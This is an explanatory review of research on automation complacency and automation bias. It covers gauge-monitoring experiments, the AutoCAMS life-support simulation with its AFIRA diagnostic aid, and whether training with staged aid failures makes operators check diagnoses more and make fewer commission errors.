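# Practising with automation failures as protection against later complacency

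## Why do people stop checking an aid that works well?

Failure practice trains people who work with automated equipment by deliberately making the equipment fail on some occasions, so that they experience a failure when it has no real consequences. It is meant to counter a habit that researchers have documented for more than thirty years. People who work with a reliable machine check it less and less, and then they miss problems it fails to report or follow it when it is wrong. The concern arose first in aviation. In 1981 Earl Wiener, who studied cockpit automation, described complacency as "a psychological state characterized by a low index of suspicion". *Multi-Task Performance in Computer-Aided Systems* (Singh, Singh and colleagues, 2008) quotes this definition in its review of the laboratory work that followed.

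A decision aid is an automated system that raises an alarm, offers a diagnosis or recommends an action, while a person stays responsible for the decision. A spell-checker, for example, underlines a suspect word and suggests a replacement, and the writer decides which word to use. Most people stop thinking about the spell-checker because it is right nearly all the time.

If a writer types "form" where she meant "from", her spellchecker doesn't flag it, because "form" is also a word, and she sends the letter with the mistake in it. This is an omission error, which means failing to notice a problem because the aid did not report it. If she misspells "definitely" and accepts the spellchecker's first suggestion, "defiantly", she makes a commission error, which means following the aid's advice when it is wrong. Rereading the sentence would have caught either mistake. Rereading is her form of verification,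 or looking up the raw data needed to confirm or refute the aid's advice before acting on it. The operator of a chemical plant would verify an alarm by looking up the pressures, flows and temperatures behind it, which takes time that other work also needs.

Complacency is checking an automated system less than its chance of failing warrants. Nobody should check everything, and some researchers argue that much of what is called complacency is a sensible use of limited time. Automation bias is relying on the aid's output instead of looking for and weighing information oneself. Complacency concerns how closely people watch the system, while automation bias concerns how they make decisions. The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) treats the two as overlapping results of how people divide their attention.

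### Watching gauges that mostly look after themselves

Before the 1990s, the evidence for complacency came largely from accident and incident reports, where it is easy to blame a pilot's attitude after the fact. In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) reported what they described as the first empirical evidence of complacency's effect on performance, from two experiments with 40 people in all. An earlier report by Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992), *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, gives most of the procedure for what appears to be the larger experiment, which had 24 participants aged 19 to 43.

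Each person sat at a computer and did three jobs at once. They used a joystick to keep a drifting circle in the middle of a window, pumped fuel between tanks to hold the two main tanks at a set level, and monitored four temperature and pressure gauges. Only the gauge monitoring was automated. The pointers normally wandered a little around the centre of the scale, but sixteen times in every ten-minute block one shifted away from it. Usually the automation detected the fault, a red light came on, and the computer corrected it within four seconds. Otherwise the green "OK" light stayed on, and the person had ten seconds to notice the pointer and press the right key before the fault cleared by itself. Every automation failure was therefore a miss, meaning that the aid gave no alarm when there was a fault.

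The experimenters varied how steady the automation was. In the constant-reliability group, the automation caught the same number of faults in every block, which was 14 of the 16 (87.5%) for half the people and 9 of the 16 (56.25%) for the other half. In the variable-reliability group, the rate switched between those two levels every ten minutes. Everyone first practised all three jobs by hand for ten minutes. The experimenters then told them that the gauges would now run automatically, that they should concentrate on the other two jobs, and that the automation was not completely reliable, so they had to supervise it and deal with any fault it missed.

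Parasuraman and colleagues expected consistent reliability to matter because of an idea they borrowed from the psychologist Ellen Langer, the premature cognitive commitment. This is a mindset that forms when a person first encounters a device and strengthens each time the device behaves the same way again. They expected that automation with consistent reliability would produce this mindset, even if that reliability was mediocre, while variable reliability would keep people's minds open.

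The results matched the experimenters' prediction. Both groups had been good at spotting faults by hand, and the difference between them in the first ten minutes of automation was not statistically significant. After the fourth block, the variable-reliability group was catching more than 80% of the automation's failures, while the constant-reliability group caught about 33%. For the last twenty minutes, the experimenters switched the automation off to simulate a total breakdown. The constant-reliability group improved but still did worse than the variable-reliability group.

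The experiment was small, with twelve people in each group if the split was even. The experimenters told both groups to concentrate on the joystick and the fuel, and that instruction probably caused some of the neglect. It cannot explain the gap between the groups, though, because both heard it. Both groups had also heard that the automation would miss things, yet the constant-reliability group still missed most of the failures.

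Surprisingly, within the constant-reliability group, people whose automation missed seven faults in every block were not significantly more watchful than people whose automation missed two. This is weak evidence, because there were perhaps six people at each level. Singh, Tiwari and Singh later tested 120 non-pilots on a similar simulation with low, moderate or high reliability, and found that high, unchanging reliability made complacency worse. Both the constancy of the reliability and its high level seem to contribute to complacency.

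People probably stop checking because their attention lapses, rather than their eyesight or understanding. In the second of the 1993 experiments, 16 people had the gauges as their only job, and Parasuraman and colleagues found that they detected failures very efficiently, whether or not the automation's reliability varied. People neglected the gauges only when other work competed for their attention. The gauges' position on the screen didn't explain the neglect either. In follow-up work that Singh and colleagues review, experimenters moved the automated gauges to the centre of the display, on top of the joystick task, and people still missed the failures because they weren't taking in what was there, although they were looking at roughly the right spot.

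Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman built a 20-item questionnaire on people's trust in everyday machines such as cash dispensers and cruise control. They concluded that a trusting attitude leads to complacent behaviour only in combination with other conditions, such as heavy workload, fatigue and unfamiliar equipment.

The automation in the 1993 study missed two faults every ten minutes, which makes it a poor model of most workplaces, where automation is far more reliable. Parasuraman and colleagues suspected that complacency would also do harm with automation that worked between 99% and 100% of the time, but they had not tested this. Molloy and Parasuraman came closer in 1996, in *Monitoring an Automated System for a Single Failure*, where the automation failed exactly once in a session. When people had several jobs to do, fewer of them caught the failure if it came late in the session than if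 it came early. A longer run of faultless service therefore left people less ready to catch the failure, though tiredness and boredom also build up over a session and could explain some of the drop. A related but disputed claim, the first-failure effect, is that people handle the first failure of a trusted aid much worse than later ones.

### More practice, and more experience

In the early 2000s, Singh, Sharma and Parasuraman tested whether longer training reduces complacency, since someone who can steer and pump fuel almost without thinking should have more attention for the gauges. They gave people either 30 or 60 minutes of practice at doing all three jobs by hand before the automated blocks began. Singh and colleagues report in their review that the extra half-hour did not reduce complacency, and that constant reliability again produced more of it than variable reliability did.

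Perhaps practice by hand is the wrong kind, and people need practice at supervising the automation. Singh, Singh and Saha (2007), in *Monitoring Performance and Mental Workload in an Automated System*, tested that with 80 non-pilots aged 19 to 25. Forty had 30 minutes of training with the gauges automated and forty had 60 minutes. Within each forty, 20 people then worked with constant reliability (87.5%) and 20 with reliability that alternated between 87.5% and 56.25%. The test lasted an hour, in six ten-minute blocks. These are the average percentages of the automation's failures that people detected:

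| | 30 minutes of training | 60 minutes of training |
|---|---|---|
| Constant reliability | 39.2% | 42.5% |
| Variable reliability | 59.0% | 59.2% |

Across both kinds of reliability, people detected 49.1% of the faults the automation missed after the shorter training and 50.8% after the longer training, a difference that was not statistically significant. Detection rates varied widely between people, with standard deviations of about 35 percentage points, so the experiment could have missed a benefit of a few points, but probably not one as large as the 18-point difference between constant and variable reliability. The longer training did make people quicker to respond and better at managing the fuel.

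In the same experiment, neglect grew with time. Singh and colleagues report that detection fell by between 23% and 40% over the six blocks under constant reliability, but by 4% or 5% under variable reliability. People using the variable automation monitored it better, but they also raised more false alarms.

In three experiments from 2005, which Singh and colleagues also review, neither longer practice by hand, longer practice with the automation, nor feedback on performance changed how many failures people detected.

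These findings come from volunteers who had spent an hour or two with a simulator, but professionals seem to be vulnerable too. Singh, Parasuraman, Deaton and Molloy put pilots through the flight simulation in 1993 and reported that they showed similar complacency about the automation's failures. Metzger and Parasuraman (2005), in *Automation in Future Air Traffic Management*, found that an aid for spotting aircraft on conflicting courses helped air traffic controllers while it worked, but that they did better by hand than with the aid when it was faulty. Professional skill may help people deal with a fault once they have noticed it, but complacency keeps them from noticing it.

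According to the abstract of the 2010 review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, complacency occurs in both novices and experts and "cannot be overcome with simple practice", and neither training nor instructions can prevent automation bias.

That last claim seems to go further than the practice experiments support. Those experiments varied how long people practised, whether they practised by hand or with the automation running, and what feedback they got. They did not compare trainees who had met a striking failure of the automation with trainees who had not. There is some evidence that the right experience changes how people watch. Mouloua, Parasuraman and Molloy (1993) gave people the usual three jobs with automation that was a constant 87.5% reliable. Halfway through the second session, some of them had to monitor the gauges themselves for ten minutes. After the automation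 resumed, these people were better at detecting its failures than they had been before, an improvement that an extra half-hour of training beforehand had not produced.

Experiencing failures does not always prevent complacency. The constant-reliability group in the 1993 experiment met at least two failures in every ten minutes and still became complacent. The most likely explanation is how the simulation handled a missed fault. If nobody pressed a key, the pointer returned to the centre after ten seconds and the green light stayed on throughout, so a person busy with the fuel had no way of knowing that anything had gone wrong. The automation may well have seemed almost faultless to that person.

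Trainees have to notice an aid's failures to learn from them, preferably before they come to trust the aid. Failure practice is based on the idea that if people stop checking an aid because they have never seen it fail, seeing it fail during training might lead them to check.

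## Do people who met failures in training check the aid more?

People who met failures in training checked the aid more in the experiment that started this line of research. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) had 24 people run a simulated life-support system with a decision aid. During training, one group met false diagnoses, in which the aid reports a fault but names the wrong cause. The other, the information-only group, was told that the aid could fail but saw it work perfectly. In the later test, the group that had met false diagnoses checked the aid's advice more thoroughly than the information-only group. It is much less certain that they made fewer errors.

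Most later laboratory experiments on failure practice use the same simulation, AutoCAMS, and measure checking in much the same way. Their results are hard to interpret without knowing what the operator sees and does.

### A life-support system that mostly runs itself

AutoCAMS is a PC simulation in which one person manages the air in a spacecraft's cabin. It grew out of the Cabin Air Management System, which Hockey, Wastell and Sauer developed to study how stress affects people doing complex work. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey describe the simulation as they used it in a sister experiment, also published in 2008. Five subsystems automatically keep the cabin's oxygen, nitrogen, carbon dioxide, temperature and pressure within a target range until a fault occurs, such as a leaking valve or a faulty sensor.

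Suppose a valve in the oxygen subsystem leaks. A master alarm comes on, and the operator clicks an icon to confirm that she has noticed it. Along with the alarm, an aid named AFIRA (Automated Fault Identification and Recovery Agent) displays a diagnosis and a list of steps for dealing with the fault, which the operator carries out herself. She opens a control window and runs the oxygen supply by hand, then selects and sends the repair order for a leaking valve from a maintenance menu. The repair takes 60 seconds. If the diagnosis was right, AFIRA displays a message that the repair has succeeded, and the operator checks that the cabin is back within its target range before switching off the alarm mode.

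If the operator follows a false diagnosis from AFIRA, she sends the wrong repair order and the leak continues. In a later version of AutoCAMS, described in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012), the warning light then stays red, and she has to keep running the subsystem by hand until she has sent the right order and the repair is complete. This makes a false diagnosis hard to overlook once someone has acted on it. In the 1993 gauge-watching experiments, by contrast, a missed fault cleared itself.

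The operator can avoid the wrong repair by checking the diagnosis first. AutoCAMS has data on gas tank levels and on gas flow rates in different parts of the system, along with a history graph of the system's values over the past four minutes. To see any of these data, the operator has to click on the particular tank, flow meter or graph, which shows its data for ten seconds and then goes blank. She can click on it again at any time.

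Each fault has its own pattern of symptoms. To check a supposed leak in an oxygen valve, for instance, an operator might look at the flow through the valve and at whether the tank is emptying too quickly. Manzey and colleagues report that in the later version, which has nine possible faults, two to four readings are enough to confirm or refute most diagnoses. For the most complex faults, the operator also has to intervene in the system to be sure of the cause.

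The operator does two other jobs at the same time. Every 60 seconds she has to remember to record one of the cabin's parameters. About once a minute, at unpredictable moments, a connection symbol appears on the screen, and she has to click it as fast as possible. These jobs are probably important for producing any complacency, as the joystick and fuel jobs were in the 1993 experiments.

Bahner and colleagues ran their companion experiment over two four-hour sessions. Trainees spent the first day learning to identify and manage faults by hand, and started working with AFIRA on the second. A trainee who then accepted its diagnoses without looking at the data was skipping a check she had already practised.

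### Turning clicks into a score

In the gauge experiments, researchers mostly inferred complacency from the failures that people missed. This is a rough measure, because a careful person can miss a fault that a careless one catches by chance. Misses also don't show how much people check during the long stretches when the automation is working well. AutoCAMS records every click, so researchers can see how much someone checked even when the aid was right.

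The verification score is the share of the data needed to check a diagnosis that the operator looked up. Bahner and colleagues first listed, for each diagnosis, the readings that an operator should look at to verify it. They then took from the log the readings she had opened after confirming the alarm and before ordering the repair, and compared the two:

$$\text{verification score} = \frac{\text{needed readings that the operator looked up}}{\text{all readings needed to check the diagnosis}}$$

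If a diagnosis needs four readings and the operator looks up three of them, her score for that fault is 0.75. Opening an unrelated reading as well doesn't change her score, because only the four needed readings count. An operator who sends the repair order without looking at any of the four scores 0, and one who looks at all of them scores 1.

An operator's chance of catching a false diagnosis depends on which readings contradict it, as well as on her score. If only one of the four does, an operator who opens three at random has a 75% chance of seeing the contradiction, and one who opens two has a 50% chance. If two of the four contradict the diagnosis, opening two at random gives an 83% chance. Real operators don't choose at random, but the example shows how someone can check most of the readings and still miss the contradiction.

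Bahner and colleagues treat a score of 1 as no complacency and a score of 0 as extreme complacency. This is a demanding standard, since an aid that is nearly always right may not warrant a complete check every time, especially when a wrong repair in a simulation has minor consequences and operators also have side tasks to do. An operator who scores 0.75 may be making a sensible compromise. The score is therefore more useful for comparing two groups who work with the same aid than for deciding whether either group checked enough.

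Comparing scores from experiments in which the aids worked differently is also risky. Manzey and colleagues review a 2002 experiment in which Lorenz, Di Nocera, Röttger and Parasuraman compared two aids on a similar task. Both aids diagnosed the fault and recommended actions, but one also carried out the actions unless the operator vetoed them within a fixed time. People using this more automated aid spent more time cross-checking its diagnoses. Manzey and colleagues caution that the result is difficult to interpret because the two groups worked under different time pressure and people improved a lot with practice.

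Finally, the log records that someone opened a reading, but not whether she took it in. Manzey and colleagues think that some commission errors come from a "looking-but-not-seeing" effect, in which people call up information that contradicts the aid but process it without much attention. If so, the verification score somewhat overstates how well people check.

### Meeting a false diagnosis, or only hearing about one

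The researchers had reason to expect failure practice to work. In earlier experiments, Lee and Moray, and Dzindolet and colleagues, had found that a single failure can sharply reduce people's trust in automation. If people neglect to check an aid because they trust it too much, a failure during training should make them check more.

Both groups in the founding experiment were told that the aid could fail. The experiment therefore compared failure practice plus a warning with a warning alone, rather than with no preparation. This is a harder test of failure practice, and a more useful one, because a warning costs an employer almost nothing and few organisations would stage failures if a sentence in the training manual worked just as well.

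Bahner, Hüper and Manzey measured how much of the relevant information people looked up before acting on the aid's recommendations. They found clear evidence of complacency, as people often checked too little to verify the advice. The group that had met false diagnoses in training was significantly less complacent than the information-only group. The extra checking was limited to the diagnoses, since these trainees did not look up more data than the others while no alarm was showing. The researchers concluded that practising with failures is a suitable way to reduce complacency, though it might not remove it completely.

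A statistically significant difference in a group of 24 people is encouraging, but it is weak evidence of how large the benefit would be elsewhere. If the split was even, each group had twelve people, and a simple comparison of groups that small has a good chance of detecting a true difference only if it is larger than about one standard deviation. Smaller benefits reach significance only when chance exaggerates them, so the real effect of failure practice on checking may be smaller than the effect in this experiment.

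A paper that Manzey, Bahner and Hüper presented at a 2006 conference of the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society reports what looks like the same finding, but it may not confirm the result with a second experiment. Bahner and colleagues summarise it in their account of the related experiment. Operators used an aid that detected and diagnosed faults and helped manage them. Those who met false diagnoses in training then cross-checked the aid's diagnoses more thoroughly than a control group that only heard failures might occur.

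The 2006 conference paper is almost certainly an early account of the experiment that the 2008 article describes in full, so the two should count as one piece of evidence. They have the same three authors, the same comparison and the same result. In 2012, when Manzey and colleagues reviewed the studies that had provided direct evidence of a link between complacency and automation bias, they listed the 2008 article and the sister experiment but not the conference paper. In *Misuse of automation*, Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey also cite the 2008 article for the claim that operators are less complacent after meeting failures in training. They then describe a new experiment that varied how long people worked with the aid before it failed.

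### Did more checking mean fewer errors?

People check an aid to avoid acting on bad advice, so the most important outcome is the number of commission errors. Manzey and colleagues report that 21% of the participants in the founding experiment (five out of 24) made one when the aid gave a false diagnosis. The sample is so small that the 95% confidence interval runs from about 7% to about 42%.

Bahner, Hüper and Manzey found that the people who made commission errors tended to be highly complacent. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick pointed out in 1999 that there are at least two ways to make such an error. Some people never look for information that could confirm or refute the aid's advice, while others have contradictory information in front of them and discount it because it conflicts with the aid's advice. Manzey and colleagues regard only the second as a decision bias in the strict sense, and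 compare the first to complacency in people who monitor automation. Training that gets people to look at more data should help with the first problem, but it may do little for people who look at the data and still follow the aid.

Manzey and colleagues report that in both the original experiment and its companion, most people who made commission errors had generally relied on the aid's diagnoses without verifying them properly. Only a minority of those who had looked up everything they needed followed the false advice. Manzey and colleagues also report that the tendency to rely on the aid unchecked was stronger among people who had never seen it fail.

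Failure practice plausibly prevents errors, since failures in training lead people to check more, and people who check more make fewer errors. But the evidence that checking reduces errors is weaker than the evidence that failures increase checking. The experimenters controlled who met failures in training, but not how much each person checked. People who check less may also be less interested in the task or less able to interpret the readings, and they might have made the same mistakes even with the right data on the screen.

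Comparing the two groups' commission errors would test the whole chain at once. In summarising the experiment, Bahner, Hüper and Manzey claim only that failure practice reduced complacency, not that it reduced these errors. With five errors in total, the experiment had very little chance of showing a reduction in them. If each group had twelve people, the difference would be statistically significant only if all five errors came from the information-only group. A four-to-one split would not be convincing, because a split at least that uneven, in either direction, would occur about a third of the time if the training had no effect on errors.

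Manzey and colleagues compare the 21% with a sister experiment, in which 75% of people followed a false diagnosis. Nobody in the sister experiment had met a false diagnosis in training, but failure practice can explain at most part of the gap. Even if all five errors in the founding experiment came from the information-only group, that group's error rate would be five out of twelve, or 42%, which is still far below 75%. Chance or some other difference between the two experiments must explain the rest. People who had never seen AFIRA name the wrong cause apparently made commission errors at very different rates in the two experiments, so only a comparison within a single, larger experiment could show how many of those errors failure practice prevents.

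## Does one early failure still protect after a long run of correct advice?

People who saw an aid fail once, at the start of a two-hour session, kept checking it more carefully than people who had not, even while it gave 20 correct diagnoses in a row. It is uncertain whether they were still less likely to follow bad advice by the end. Among the people who worked that long, three who had not seen the early failure followed bad advice, as did two who had.

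An aid that fails during training may then work well for months, giving people time to relax again. Manzey and colleagues tested a small-scale version of this problem in the second experiment of their 2012 paper. Reichenbach and colleagues had already presented the same experiment at a conference in 2010, with the same students and results, so the two publications count as one piece of evidence.

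### Eighty-eight students and a false diagnosis

The 88 participants were engineering students, 65 men and 23 women, with an average age of 24. On the first of three days in the laboratory, they spent about four hours learning to run AutoCAMS and to diagnose seven possible faults by hand. On the second day they took a 45-minute test, and only those who passed could continue. On the third day they first used AFIRA, the decision aid, in a brief practice in which all its diagnoses were correct. The experimenters told them that AFIRA was highly reliable but not perfect, and that they should always cross-check a diagnosis before confirming it.

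This version of AFIRA automated more than the one in Bahner and colleagues' companion experiment, where operators carried out the repair themselves. Once a student confirmed the diagnosis, AFIRA managed the fault and ordered the repair. The student only had to accept or reject the diagnosis, after checking it as much as she chose.

The experimenters then randomly assigned the students to four groups of 22. AFIRA misdiagnosed the first fault of the session for two of the groups and gave the other two groups correct advice. It then correctly diagnosed either five faults (one 30-minute block) or 20 faults (four blocks). At the end, all the groups received a false diagnosis, and the experimenters recorded who followed it. They had told everyone to expect five blocks so that nobody could guess when the session would end.

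| Group | First fault of the session | Correct diagnoses that followed | End of the session |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Correct diagnosis | 5 in all | False diagnosis |
| 2 | False diagnosis | 5 | False diagnosis |
| 3 | Correct diagnosis | 20 in all | False diagnosis |
| 4 | False diagnosis | 20 | False diagnosis |

Because everyone heard the warning, the two groups that started with correct advice were information-only groups, like the one in the founding experiment.

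The experiment supports failure practice only by analogy, because the early failure came at the start of the work session and not in training, as it had in the founding experiment. A trainee may dismiss a failure during practice as an exercise staged by the instructor, whereas a failure on the first real fault is direct evidence about the aid. A staged failure in training could therefore have a weaker effect. The experiment also did not test delays of days or weeks, since at most two hours of work separated the failure from the test.

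Manzey and colleagues do not report how many of the 44 students in groups 2 and 4 followed the early false diagnosis. Presumably some ordered the wrong repair and others spotted the mistake in time, but the experiment cannot show whether both experiences had the same effect.

### Trust came back, and the extra checking stayed

To see whether the effect of the early failure faded, Manzey and colleagues compared how thoroughly groups 3 and 4 checked AFIRA over the four blocks. They counted only the faults that AFIRA diagnosed correctly. The students who had seen an early failure opened 97.4% of the readings they needed to verify a diagnosis, compared with 92.0% for those who had not seen one. The difference was statistically significant and did not change significantly from block to block.

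The practical difference is small. If a diagnosis needs three readings on average, 20 diagnoses need 60. At these rates, a student who had never seen AFIRA fail skipped about five of the 60, and a student who had seen it fail skipped one or two. The difference was still fairly large relative to the variation among students, at about 0.8 standard deviations, because almost everyone checked nearly everything and so their scores varied little.

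The students in group 4 did not take significantly longer over their checks. They opened only about one extra reading every six faults, so an experiment of this size could hardly have detected the added time.

Manzey and colleagues had expected a long run of correct advice to make people check less, and a failure to make them check more, with the failure having the stronger effect. But even the students who never saw a failure until the end checked about as much in the fourth block as in the first. This limits what the experiment can show about how long the effect of an early failure lasts, because the comparison group did not become more complacent over the two hours either. In a job where people gradually stop checking, the effect might also fade, or it might matter much more.

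The first experiment in the 2012 paper had a similar result. Students who worked with AFIRA for three 40-minute blocks opened 93.5% of the readings they needed, with no significant decline. They gradually stopped opening readings that were useful but not necessary. Manzey and colleagues interpret this as learning to check efficiently, which seems fair, since the students kept opening the readings they needed to test the diagnosis.

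Trust followed a different pattern from checking. The students rated their trust in AFIRA on a ten-point scale before each block and at the end of the session. The experimenters hid this question among 17 others about the simulation so that the students would not guess what answers the experimenters were looking for.

Both groups trusted AFIRA a good deal after the practice run. In group 3, trust rose further over the first three blocks, then fell sharply after the false diagnosis at the end, to slightly below where it had started. In group 4, trust fell sharply after the early failure and was still low after five correct diagnoses. It then recovered slowly but never reached group 3's level. When AFIRA failed a second time, trust in group 4 fell again, but by less than after the first failure.

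Manzey and colleagues estimate that it took about 20 correct diagnoses to make up for the trust lost through one failure. This figure is rough because nobody measured trust after exactly 20 correct diagnoses. The students rated their trust at the start of the fourth block, when AFIRA had diagnosed only 15 faults correctly since the early failure, and next rated it after AFIRA had failed again.

In this experiment the students regained much of their trust in AFIRA without going back to skipping readings. That is still useful to trainers, who might worry that a failure makes people more careful only while they distrust the aid. Perhaps the early failure established a habit of full checking that no longer depended on trust. Checking also took only a few clicks per fault, so the students had little reason to stop. People whose checks take ten minutes might not keep them up for as long.

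### Eleven errors among 88 people

Far fewer of the students who had seen an early failure followed the false diagnosis at the end of the session:

| | After 5 correct diagnoses | After 20 correct diagnoses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No earlier failure | 6 of 22 (27%) | 3 of 22 (14%) | 9 of 44 (20%) |
| One failure at the start | 0 of 22 (0%) | 2 of 22 (9%) | 2 of 44 (5%) |

Manzey and colleagues report that the overall difference, nine errors against two, is statistically significant (p < 0.03). Their chi-squared test relies on an approximation that is poor when there are few errors. Fisher's exact test, which does not need the approximation, gives a 4.9% probability that 11 errors would split at least as unevenly as nine to two if chance alone decided which group each error fell in. This is just under the usual 5% threshold. If one of the nine students who erred had caught the false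 diagnosis, the probability would have been 8.9%.

Nearly all of the difference comes from the short sessions. After five correct diagnoses, six students in one group and none in the other followed the false diagnosis, a split that would happen by chance about 2% of the time. After 20 correct diagnoses, three students in one group and two in the other followed it.

The numbers are also too small to show that the protection wore off. If the true error rate after an early failure were 9% in both the short and the long sessions, a group of 22 would quite often make no errors. The gap between the groups narrowed mainly because the students without an early failure made fewer errors in the longer session, three instead of six. If long experience of good advice makes people careless, they should have made more. An exact test of whether the early failure helped less after 20 correct diagnoses than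 after five gives a p-value of about 0.16, so the experiment is compatible with either fading or lasting protection.

The results for checking and for errors also come from different comparisons. Manzey and colleagues report checking only for groups 3 and 4, which worked for two hours, and the number of people who made errors in those groups differed by one. Errors clearly differed between groups 1 and 2, but the paper does not compare how much those groups checked. So it does not show both more checking and clearly fewer errors for any pair of groups.

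Manzey and colleagues nevertheless conclude that near-perfect checking lowered the probability of a commission error. This is plausible, but the experiment gives much better evidence that an early failure has a lasting effect on checking than on errors. An experiment would need about 200 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the error rate from 20% to 10%.

The experiment is also a small test of the first-failure effect, since the final false diagnosis was the first failure for half of the students and the second for the others. Nine students in the first group got it wrong, compared with two in the second. This is consistent with the effect, though the same doubts about the numbers apply. Even so, 35 of the 44 students who had never seen AFIRA give a false diagnosis rejected the first one.

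### Three ways to follow a wrong diagnosis

Students followed AFIRA's false advice for different reasons, and more checking would not have helped all of them. Manzey and colleagues add a third cause of commission errors, the looking-but-not-seeing effect, to the two that Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had pointed out.

Suppose AFIRA diagnoses a faulty sensor when a valve is actually blocked, and a low flow reading would reveal the blockage. An operator who never opens the flow reading has not checked the diagnosis. One who glances at the reading and moves on as if it were normal has looked without taking it in. One who notices that the flow is low but decides AFIRA's diagnosis must be right has discounted the evidence.

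The first experiment in the paper showed that checking is not always enough. Of its 56 engineering students, 14 diagnosed every fault by hand. The other 42 used one of three versions of AFIRA, which offered a diagnosis alone, a diagnosis with a list of recommended actions, or a diagnosis followed by an automatic repair. AFIRA diagnosed 18 faults in a row correctly and then gave a false diagnosis, the first failure any of these students had seen.

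Eighteen of the 42 students followed the false diagnosis. The version of AFIRA made no significant difference, with six, seven and five errors in the three groups of 14. Of the 14 students who worked by hand, 13 diagnosed the fault correctly, so the aid's advice evidently misled people who could probably have found the right answer without it.

Only seven of the 18 had not opened all the readings they needed. The other 11 had opened them all, including the ones that contradicted AFIRA, before ordering the wrong repair.

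To find out why some students followed AFIRA's false diagnosis, Manzey and colleagues compared how long students spent on each reading. While AFIRA was right, the students who later followed the false diagnosis spent about as long per reading as those who later caught it. When AFIRA was wrong, those who caught the mistake slowed down sharply, while the others kept their usual pace.

This suggests, though only indirectly, that they were checking without paying much attention. People who notice a contradiction stop to think about it, so the slower pace may only show that they had noticed, and it does not explain why the others didn't. The evidence also doesn't entirely rule out discounting, since someone who is confident in the aid could dismiss a contradiction quickly.

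In the second experiment, Manzey and colleagues therefore stopped the simulation as soon as each student had accepted or rejected the final diagnosis, and asked the student directly what AFIRA had diagnosed, which readings they had opened to check it, and how the critical readings related to one another.

Of the eleven students who had followed the false diagnosis, six had not opened all the necessary readings. The other five had, but four of them could not correctly report what they had seen. Three of those four said that the nitrogen flow was at its standard level, when it had been much lower, and the fourth could not recall a critical relation between two readings. The remaining student reported all the contradictory information correctly but had followed AFIRA anyway, and could not give a clear reason.

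| What the student had done before following the false diagnosis | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Had not opened all the necessary readings | 7 | 6 |
| Had opened them all | 11 | 5 |
| – but could not report them correctly | not asked | 4 |
| – and reported them correctly | not asked | 1 |
| All commission errors | 18 | 11 |

By contrast, only four of the 77 students who rejected the false diagnosis could not recall all the necessary readings they had checked. Manzey and colleagues conclude that most commission errors come from a withdrawal of attention. In ten of the 11 errors in the second experiment, the student either looked at too little or did not take in what was there. They see this as support for the attention-based model in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*.

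The three wrong reports about nitrogen flow may also reflect the students' expectations, since a standard flow is what they would have seen if AFIRA's diagnosis had been right. They may have seen what the diagnosis led them to expect, or read the number properly and misremembered it after committing themselves to the diagnosis. A questionnaire given after the decision cannot separate these possibilities from simple inattention. Manzey and colleagues thought such a bias unlikely in the first experiment, because the students were well trained and the readings unmistakably contradicted AFIRA.

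Other researchers have also noticed that people can look at information without using it to check advice. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, a 2017 paper about the alerts doctors see when prescribing medicines by computer, notes that some people make commission errors even after consulting the relevant information, and that the causes of automation bias remain unclear. Eye-tracking can give a better indication than mouse clicks of how people use what they look at. In *Eye-Tracking Evidence That Verifiable Explanations Support Visual Evidence Checking* (2026), people who read chest X-rays with the help of an AI system looked back and forth between its output and the X-ray more often when its advice was wrong. That resembles how the successful students slowed down over AFIRA's false diagnosis.

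Seeing an aid fail might make people read more attentively as well as open more readings, but we can't tell from this experiment, because Manzey and colleagues do not break the three routes down by group. Only two of the 11 errors came from students who had seen an early failure, so at least three of the five students who opened everything and still followed AFIRA had not seen one. An early failure that makes people more attentive could explain this, but so could chance, because half of all the students had seen no early failure.

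Students made 29 commission errors across the two experiments, and in 16 of them the student had already opened every necessary reading. Failure practice could have prevented those 16 only by changing how the students read the data or how much weight they gave it.

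## Does practice with one kind of failure protect against another?

Practice with one kind of failure probably gives little protection against another. Most experiments have dealt with false diagnoses, but an aid can also fail by giving no alarm at all. Bahner and colleagues tested practice with such misses in the companion to the founding experiment. People who had experienced misses in training watched the system more closely when no alarm was showing, and most of them caught the first fault that the aid missed in the later test. But they checked the aid's diagnoses no more than the information-only group did, and about three quarters of all participants followed a false one, in almost equal numbers from each group.

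The original experiment found the reverse. Practice with false diagnoses made people check diagnoses more, but they didn't look at more data between alarms. Designers of this kind of training therefore have to choose which failures to stage, and a bad choice could leave trainees unprepared for a failure they haven't practised with.

### An aid with two jobs

AFIRA, the aid in AutoCAMS, detects faults and identifies their causes. Either function can fail on its own. For example, AFIRA can miss a leaking valve completely, or it can raise the alarm promptly but wrongly identify a faulty sensor as the cause.

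Misses and false diagnoses take different kinds of checking to catch, and an operator could be very good at one kind and neglect the other. To catch a miss, she has to keep looking through the cabin's readings while no alarm is on and nothing seems wrong. To catch a false diagnosis, she has to open a few particular readings when an alarm already has her attention.

It can also be sensible to trust an aid more in one job than in the other. If a car's oil light fails to come on when the oil is low, the driver has good reason to start checking the dipstick. She has less reason to doubt the fault codes a mechanic reads to find out why a light came on, because a broken oil sensor has little effect on them.

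Researchers who study simple warning systems similarly distinguish compliance, which is acting on a warning, from reliance, which is taking no precautions because there is no warning. Someone who leaves the house when the smoke alarm sounds is complying with it, and someone who goes to bed without checking the stove because the alarm is quiet is relying on it. According to Bahner and colleagues, several studies suggest that misses and false alarms affect compliance and reliance differently, though researchers still disagree about whether the two are independent. Nobody knew whether the distinction would hold for a more complex aid such as AFIRA.

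### Two missed faults out of ten

Bahner and colleagues recruited 24 engineering students, 20 men and four women, with an average age of 24. None had used AutoCAMS before. The researchers excluded one man who did not follow the instructions for detecting faults, which left 23.

On the second day, the students practised with AFIRA in three 20-minute units that contained ten faults in all. The experimenters warned all the students that AFIRA could fail and told them to cross-check it. For the information-only group, AFIRA handled all ten faults correctly. For the other group, it missed two of the ten, but every diagnosis it displayed was correct.

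A trainee can easily overlook a miss and learn nothing from it, as seems to have happened in the 1993 gauge experiments. To prevent this, the experimenters asked the trainees to record every fault and told them after each unit how well they had done. The practice combined two missed faults with feedback, so the experiment can't show whether the misses would have worked on their own.

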